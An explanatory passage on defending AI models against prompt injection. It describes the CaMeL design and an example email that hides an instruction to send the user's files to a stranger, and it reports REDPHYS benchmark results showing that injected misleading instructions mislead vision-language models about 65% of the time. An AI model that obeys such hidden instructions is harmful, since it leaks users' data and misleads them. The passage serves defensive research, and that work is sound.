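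*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents CaMeL, a system that restricts what the hidden instructions can influence. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another extracts facts from the untrusted material but can't send messages or use other tools. The software that runs the program tracks where every piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses.

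Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email and send the summary to Bob. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The program that carries out the user's request has no step that sends files, and a rule can forbid sending anything to an address that came from the email. The defence works however persuasive the hidden text is, because the software doesn't have to recognise it as an attack.

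This limits what the assistant can do. If the user asks it to "do whatever my manager's email says", the email has to determine the next steps, which the rules prevent. The designers can have the assistant ask the user to approve each step, but people who see many approval requests may stop reading them.

Larger language models don't seem to solve the problem on their own. In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) tested 13 models on 832 questions about pictures, covering subjects such as driving and robot arms. Without an attack, the models answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on average. Attacks that added misleading instructions to the question succeeded 64.8% of the time.

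| Model | Correct without an attack | Success rate of added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 71.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion, trained for physical reasoning | 63.2% | 76.8% |

The largest Qwen3.5 model was more accurate than the smallest on ordinary questions but no harder to mislead. In this test, any wrong answer about the scene counts as a successful attack, so the success rates probably include some questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Even so, the success rates are about twice the ordinary error rate.

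Lou and colleagues placed the misleading text in the same prompt as the question, so the models had no reliable way to tell which words came from the user. A system that tracked the source of each piece of text could separate the misleading text from the question. But if the false instruction is on a sign in the scene, the model has to read the sign to answer the question. Rules about data flow can stop the sign from triggering a forbidden action, but they can't guarantee that the model describes the scene correctly.
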